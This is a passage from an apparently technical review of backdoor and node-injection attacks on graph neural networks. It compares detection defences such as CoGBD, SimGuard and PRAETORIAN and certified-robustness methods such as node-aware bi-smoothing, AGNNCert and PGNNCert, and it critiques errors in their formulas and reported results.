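Pan and Chen give this as the reason CoGBD does more than delete triggers. It first trains a GCN with two decoders, one that reconstructs each node's own features x and one that reconstructs the aggregated features m of its neighbours. With the reconstructions written as x̂ and m̂, a node's error is

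‖x − x̂‖² + α‖m − m̂‖² + β‖x − m̂‖².

The last term is large when a node's features don't fit its neighbourhood. CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It cuts the edges of flagged nodes without labels, which may be triggers, and trains the model to be less confident in the labels of the other flagged nodes. It weights each node according to the size of its error. The printed formula for this weighting has the wrong sign, so it assigns the lowest suspicion to the nodes with the largest errors, contrary to the description.

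On OGB-arxiv, leaving out any one of the three error terms raised UGBA's attack success rate from 3% to 43–56%. Leaving out the last one raised DPGBA's success rate from almost zero to 79%.

On Cora, CoGBD reduced DPGBA's ASR to zero while clean accuracy was 84.7%, slightly above that of a GCN trained on the clean graph. An average class on Cora contains a seventh of the nodes, so accuracy should have fallen noticeably if rejecting the triggers had also meant rejecting genuine class-y neighbourhoods. DPGBA's triggers must therefore differ from such neighbourhoods in some way the model can learn. The same test is much less informative on OGB-arxiv, where an average class holds only 2.5% of the nodes, so the model could lose most of one class with little effect on overall accuracy.

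Liu and colleagues' defence, SimGuard, instead keeps removing triggers at test time. It searches the training graph for dense clusters of nodes with nearly identical features and discards any cluster whose members vary in degree. This catches triggers that have collapsed into one. To catch UGBA's triggers, SimGuard ranks nodes by their average distance from a set of nodes assumed to be clean and splits the ranking at its largest gap. It then trains a detector to represent triggers close together and far from clean nodes. The detector can check new nodes without clustering the whole graph again.

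SimGuard found every trigger in training, and on most graphs it rarely flagged a clean node. The ASR fell below 10% on all six graphs against four attacks, except against DPGBA on Flickr, where it was 87.1% without a defence and 86.1% with SimGuard. But more than 99% of the attacked nodes there had the same prediction as before the attack, so the model must have already put most of them in class y, and the undefended 87.1% was misleading as a measure of the attack's effect.

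### Two results for RIGBD on PubMed

With RIGBD as the defense against UGBA on the three-class PubMed dataset, the attack success rate was 97.0% in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 11.8% in Pan and Chen's. Both groups used a GCN and compared RIGBD with their own method, but other details of their experiments differed.

| | Liu and colleagues | Pan and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned nodes | 40, if they kept UGBA's original setting | 160 |
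| ASR without a defence | 93.5% | 99.5% |
| Clean accuracy without a defence | 82.3% | 85.1% |
| ASR with RIGBD | 97.0% | 11.8% |
| Clean accuracy with RIGBD | 76.7% | 84.5% |

In Liu and colleagues' run, RIGBD failed because it detected none of the triggers. When they supplied the list of poisoned nodes, the same method cut the attack success rate to 1.4%.

The smaller number of poisoned nodes could have made detection harder, but other results point to a problem with how they ran RIGBD. Against GTA on PubMed, RIGBD found every trigger, but 99 of every 100 nodes it flagged were clean. It then trained the model not to predict the flagged nodes' labels, and clean accuracy fell to 5.3%. Against DPGBA, clean accuracy fell to 1.9%, far worse than random guessing among three classes. In Pan and Chen's runs, RIGBD's clean accuracy on PubMed stayed between 83% and 86% against every attack.

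Pan and Chen's figure therefore better shows what RIGBD can do when it works properly. The other result suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings. This matters because a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune the settings against it. Running each version with both 40 and 160 poisoned nodes would show how much of the difference comes from the attack.

### Whether nodes regain their earlier prediction

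A low ASR means only that attacked nodes no longer receive class y. A defence that moves a paper from "theory" to "genetics" lowers the ASR even if the paper belongs under "neural networks". Liu and colleagues therefore propose the recovery rate, the share of attacked nodes whose prediction after the defence matches their prediction before the attack.

Their printed formula instead counts nodes that are outside class y both before the attack and after the defence, so the misplaced paper above would count as recovered. The results seem to follow the description in words. When OD left UGBA at 100% on Cora, the printed formula would have given a recovery rate of zero, but the reported rate was 17%, presumably because the model had put that share of the nodes in class y before the attack.

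They argue that defences like RIGBD must recover few nodes. Such a defence trains the model away from class y but doesn't know which class is right. Let K be the number of classes and ρ the share of attacked nodes that the model put in class y before the attack. Those nodes can't recover, because the defence pushes them out of y. If the trigger hides all other evidence and the rest spread evenly over the K − 1 remaining classes, each has a chance of 1/(K − 1) of landing in its earlier class. The expected recovery rate is then

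(1 − ρ)/(K − 1).

As a test, the table compares the recovery rates of the RIGBD version that is given the poisoned nodes with the highest value the formula permits, which occurs at ρ = 0.

| Dataset | Classes | Formula, at most | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 16.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 24.7% |
| PubMed | 3 | 50.0% | 40.7% | 79.5% | 32.6% |
| Flickr | 7 | 16.7% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 9.3% |
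| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 2.6% | 36.5% | 2.2% | 48.6% |

The formula fits some cases well and others badly. Where recovery is much higher than the formula gives, the target's own features and old neighbours must still have influenced the prediction, contrary to the assumption that the trigger hides them. Even so, most attacked nodes on Cora were misclassified despite perfect detection. SimGuard, which removes the trigger itself, recovered at least 95% of nodes on every graph.

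### Attackers who know the defence

SimGuard relies on triggers being alike, so an attacker would naturally try to make them differ. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the attacker's loss that penalises similarity between triggers, with a weight of 1, 25 or 50. On PubMed and Physics, SimGuard still cut the ASR to below 4%. On Cora, the largest weight reduced the ASR to 59.4% with no defence in place.

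With a weight of 25 on Cora, the table gives an ASR of 81.8% after the defence but a recovery rate of 94.8%. Both figures can be right only if the model put most targets in class y from the start. The other Cora results rule that out, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

The test is also mild, because the triggers formed clusters despite the penalty. It shows that this generator has trouble producing varied triggers, but an attacker could get variety in other ways. For example, EUMC takes its triggers from different parts of the real graph, and Liu and colleagues did not test SimGuard against it.

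To change a prediction, a trigger must have enough influence on the target. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tries to base a defence on this requirement, which an attacker can't avoid. The attacker can concentrate the influence in a few nodes or spread it over many, and the defence, PRAETORIAN, looks for both.

To measure a node's external influence, the method hides the node's features and records how much its neighbours' predicted probabilities change. To measure internal correlation, it hides a node's features and uses a trained network to reconstruct them from the surrounding nodes. An unusually small error is suspicious, because triggers that repeat a pattern are easy to predict. OD and CoGBD instead treat large errors as suspicious, which may be why OD can miss repeated triggers.

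In the one-layer example, the attacker must choose between one trigger with a large feature value and several with smaller ones. Hiding the features of a single trigger at (0, 2.8) returns u to its old class. With eight triggers at (0, 1), y leads by 1.12, and hiding one reduces the lead only to 0.91. Each of the eight nodes has little influence, but identical nodes around one paper are easy to reconstruct from each other.

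PRAETORIAN combines the two scores and passes the result along the edges, so that a suspicious trigger also raises its target's score. It then ranks the labelled nodes by score and flags those above the largest gap, keeping as suspects only groups of at least five with the same label. Finally, it removes the suspected triggers and poisoned nodes from the training graph and trains the model to stop associating them with that label.

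Across four datasets, Yang and colleagues report an average ASR of 0.55% and a loss of 0.62 percentage points in clean accuracy with PRAETORIAN. It found 91% of trigger nodes and 95% of poisoned nodes, and more than 98% of its flags in each group were correct. The comparison with other defences is less clear, because Yang and colleagues give their average ASR as 20% or more in the abstract but 35% or more in the introduction. They also applied Prune and OD only during training, although both can run at test time too.

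They then tested attackers who tried to avoid detection by both scores. One added random noise to the triggers to make them harder to reconstruct from each other. On Cora, this attacker could still reach an ASR of 80% or more, but only by injecting many nodes, which changed the graph conspicuously and usually lowered clean accuracy. Attackers who left all labels unchanged reached at most 18.1%, about what an attack with no effect scored on Cora in the earlier clean-label experiments.

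## Proofs that a limited injection cannot change the prediction

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one, as the similarity tests did once attackers designed nodes to pass them. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack, known or new, can change a model's prediction for a node u by injecting up to s nodes with up to t edges each. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the model's weights, links the new nodes anywhere and gives them any features.

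No useful certificate of this kind can exist for a linearised GCN, because even one injected node with one edge can give u any representation. The certificates below therefore apply to a different kind of model, which takes a vote over many altered versions of the graph.

### Voting over randomly thinned graphs

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, use randomised smoothing, which means classifying many random versions of an input and predicting the most common answer. Their method has three steps:

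1. Make a copy of the graph. Delete each node's edges with probability p_n, which counts as deleting the node, and delete each edge separately with probability p_e.
2. Run an ordinary GNN on the copy and record the class it gives u. If u has lost all its edges, the GNN classifies it from its own features.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times and predict the class with the most votes.

An injected node without edges cannot affect u, so the attacker can change votes only in copies where some injected node keeps an edge. An injected node w loses all its edges if the copy deletes w. It also does so if w survives but every edge disappears, either directly or because the copy deletes the node at the other end. The probability that all s injected nodes are isolated is therefore at least

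q = (p_n + (1 − p_n) · (p_n + (1 − p_n) · p_e)^t)^s.

Suppose p_n = p_e = 0.9 and each injected node has five edges. If an injected node w survives, it loses each edge with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and all five with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. So w is isolated with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.951 ≈ 0.995, and ten such nodes are all isolated with probability 0.952.

Ten injected nodes can thus affect at most 4.8% of the votes. At worst, all these votes move from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 9.6 percentage points. If the lead was larger than that before the attack, the prediction cannot change.

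| Injected nodes | Chance that all are isolated | Lead needed, in points | Chance if the copies delete only edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 1.0 | 59.0% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 9.6 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 43.6 | 0.0% |
| 141 | 50.0% | almost 100 | 0.0% |

No lead can exceed 100 points, so 141 nodes is the limit for these settings. The last column shows why the method deletes nodes as well as edges.

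Lai and colleagues state a weaker condition in their Theorem 1. If p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the leading class and the runner-up, they certify the prediction when q(p₁ − p₂ + 1) > 1. For ten nodes, this requires a lead of only 5.0 points. But they assume in the proof that the isolation of the injected nodes is independent of the vote on the clean graph, which is false because deleting u affects both.

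In one counterexample, p_n = 0.1, p_e = 0.5, u has many neighbours, and the single injected node w is linked only to u. Suppose the GNN predicts the old class when u has only its real neighbours, and y when u has no edges or is linked to w. Without the attack, the old class leads by 90% to 10%. Since q = 0.595 and 0.595 × 1.8 = 1.07, the theorem certifies the prediction. With w attached, the old class gets a vote only if u survives and its edge to w does not. This happens in 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5% of copies, so the prediction changes to y. Requiring a lead of more than 2(1 − q), as in the table, avoids this error.

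### What the guarantee costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes whose prediction is both correct and certified. On Cora-ML, an ordinary GCN was 81.6% accurate. The smoothed model was 73.5% accurate, and its certified accuracy against ten injected nodes with five edges each was 72.9%. On Citeseer, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.4%, and certified accuracy was 66.6%.

The certified budget on Cora-ML averaged 100.6 injected nodes, counting misclassified papers as zero. Since about 73% of the papers had a certificate, the average among those was about 138, close to the limit of 141. The votes on these papers must have been nearly unanimous, so the error in Theorem 1 probably makes little difference to these figures.

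The average can be this high only if both deletion probabilities are about 0.9, which also explains the unanimity. A real citation survives only if both papers and the edge survive, which happens in one copy in a thousand. A paper with six neighbours therefore loses all of them in more than 99% of copies. The GNN then classifies it almost entirely from its own words, which is largely why fake neighbours have so little effect on the prediction.

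Injecting nodes after training, however many, cannot change the predictions of an ordinary neural network that never uses the graph, and this protection requires no extra computation. A certified GNN is therefore useful only if it is more accurate than that network, and Lai and colleagues left out settings where it was not.

The method can also cover nodes injected before training. The defender then trains a new GNN on each random copy, and Lai and colleagues used 1,000 copies. The loss of accuracy can be much larger. On Cora-ML, with p_n = 0.9 and p_e = 0.8, accuracy without an attack was 57.1%, and certified accuracy against ten injected nodes was 31.1%.

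A variant that ignores copies in which u has no edges reportedly reached 78.4% and 53.3%. However, the results for that setting also include certificates against 20 to 50 injected nodes, where q is below one half and the variant's own theorem cannot certify anything. The variant's figures therefore need checking.

### One attacker and many targets

The certificates above apply to each target separately, as if the attacker could build a new graph for each one. An attacker who wants to change many predictions at once has to divide the injected nodes among the targets. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this constraint to bound how many predictions can change in total.

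For each target, they bound the probability that a message from an injected node reaches it in a random copy. In a two-layer GNN, only paths of one or two edges matter. They count a target as lost if this probability is at least half its lead, the safer condition described above. They then look for the edge placement that makes the most targets count as lost.

Finding the best placement exactly is too slow for large budgets, so the method lets the attacker use fractions of edges. This turns the search into a linear programme that takes about a minute for 140 injected nodes. The fractional attacker is at least as strong as a real one, so the guarantee still holds, but the method certifies fewer nodes than the exact solution would.

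The table gives the share of 100 correctly classified targets that each method certifies. Each injected node may have four edges on Citeseer and six on Cora-ML.

| Injected nodes | Citeseer, separately | Citeseer, collectively | Cora-ML, separately | Cora-ML, collectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 97.8% |
| 50 | 0% | 93.0% | 100% | 94.8% |
| 100 | 0% | 86.2% | 100% | 90.0% |
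| 140 | 0% | 81.2% | 0% | 86.2% |

The separate certificates all fail once q falls below one half, while the collective one weakens gradually. Both kinds use the same votes, so a defender can compute both and keep the better result.

For a single chosen node u, though, the collective certificate gives no additional guarantee, because an attacker who cares only about u can spend the whole budget on it. The certificate guarantees that about 81 of the 100 Citeseer targets keep their predictions, but not which ones.

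### Splitting the graph into parts

Random copies give a guarantee that holds only with a chosen level of confidence, here 99%, because the defender must estimate the vote shares from a sample. Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, avoid sampling by splitting the graph into fixed parts, each with all the nodes but only some of the edges. A hash function, which always turns the same label into the same random-looking number, assigns the edges to parts. A trained GNN classifies u once in each part, and the most common class becomes the prediction.

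If the method assigns each edge separately, an injected node with five edges can affect five parts. Li and Wang therefore propose a second version that replaces each edge with two arrows, one in each direction, and puts all arrows leaving a node into the same part. An injected node w can then send messages in only one part, so it changes at most one vote, however many edges it has. This holds only if the arrows from an existing node to w do not change the messages that node sends to others, which is true of the plain average in Li and Wang's formulas.

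Suppose 60 parts vote 45 to 15 for the old class. Fourteen injected nodes can change at most 14 votes, which leaves the old class ahead by 31 to 29. Even if w produces an exact match in its own part, it gains only one vote. The same proof covers deleted nodes. A defender can therefore use it on a graph that may already contain injected nodes, because removing them is also a change within the budget.

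Li and Wang report certified accuracy of about 70% against 200 changes. In the version with directed edges, each injected node counts as one change. Accuracy without an attack fell from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 82% on PubMed. Classifying and certifying the Cora-ML test nodes took 7.5 seconds, compared with 1,658 seconds for node-aware bi-smoothing.

In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to attacks made before training. Their method, PGNNCert, trains a separate GNN on each part, so an injected node affects only one of the models. With 50 parts, it certifies some predictions against up to 25 injected nodes, the maximum possible with 50 votes.

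Splitting the graph has the same weakness as thinning it. A Cora-ML paper with six neighbours can have neighbours in at most six of the 50 parts, and the models on the other parts classify it from its own words alone. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that PGNNCert's certified accuracy against edge changes was lower than the accuracy of an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges, on every dataset they tested.

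Their own method, ST-GPA, is meant to restore some of the lost structure. It trains a GNN on each part, adds edges between nodes that this GNN confidently puts in the same class, and then trains a second GNN on the result. Accuracy without an attack rose to about 76%, apparently on Cora-ML, where the network without edges scored 74.0%, so using the graph added only about two points. ST-GPA covers changed edges and labels but not injected nodes.

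### Certificates against backdoors

PGNNCert can cover both the triggers planted before training and the one attached to the target later. Each trigger node affects only one part, so the defender can count all the injected nodes together against the limit. But an attack like UGBA on Cora, with ten poisoned nodes and three-node triggers, injects 33 nodes including the trigger on the target, which exceeds the limit of 25. The guarantee also fails if the attacker changes training labels, because all the models train on the same labels.

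AGNNCert takes the trained model as given. Even if the model has a backdoor, attaching a three-node trigger to u changes at most three votes. However, Li and Wang warn that poisoned training may already have reduced the lead in votes, in which case the certificate covers a smaller injection.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues analyse training directly instead of using a vote in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024). An infinitely wide network trained with a particular loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, and their certificate, QPCert, relies on this equivalence. A support vector machine is a classifier that depends on the data only through a table of similarities between nodes. Its solution, unlike the weights of an ordinary GNN, satisfies a known set of equations and inequalities.

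The certificate first bounds how much the attacker can change each similarity. It then searches all the classifiers consistent with those bounds for the one least favourable to the original prediction. If even that classifier keeps the prediction, no allowed attack can change it. The search is a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and its size grows with the number of labelled nodes. For a finite-width network, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough.

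QPCert covers changes of limited size to the features of a limited set of existing nodes. In a backdoor attack, the changed features can include the target's own at test time. The edges, labels and number of nodes stay fixed, so the certificate doesn't cover node injection.

### Beyond the certified budget

A model can remain accurate under an attack larger than its certificate covers. Lai, Zhu and colleagues injected 50 nodes into Cora-ML before training, using the attack with the homophily term described earlier. Their smoothed model's certified accuracy at that budget was only 0.8%, but its actual accuracy fell from 57.1% to just 54.3%. When Li, Pang and colleagues changed 40 nodes and edges, well above PGNNCert's limit, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 66.1%.

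These results do not show that the models are safe beyond their budgets either, because neither attack was designed against a vote. Gosch, Chen and colleagues also found that edges chosen to mislead a single GCN had little effect on their ensemble. They point out that there is no established way to optimise an attack against such an ensemble, so the size of attack needed to change its prediction is unknown.

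A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same under any injection within the budget, which is useful only if the original prediction was right. Certification can also cause the over-robustness described earlier. If ten real papers on a new topic cite u, a model certified against ten injected nodes keeps its prediction even if the right answer has changed.

Choosing a budget means assuming a limit on the attacker. Allowing ten edges per injected node instead of five roughly halved the average certified budget of node-aware bi-smoothing on Cora-ML, from 100.6 nodes to 51.4. On a site where anyone can register accounts, the defender may have no good reason to expect the attacker to stay below either number. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes existing certificates as limited to restricted attacks and modest budgets.
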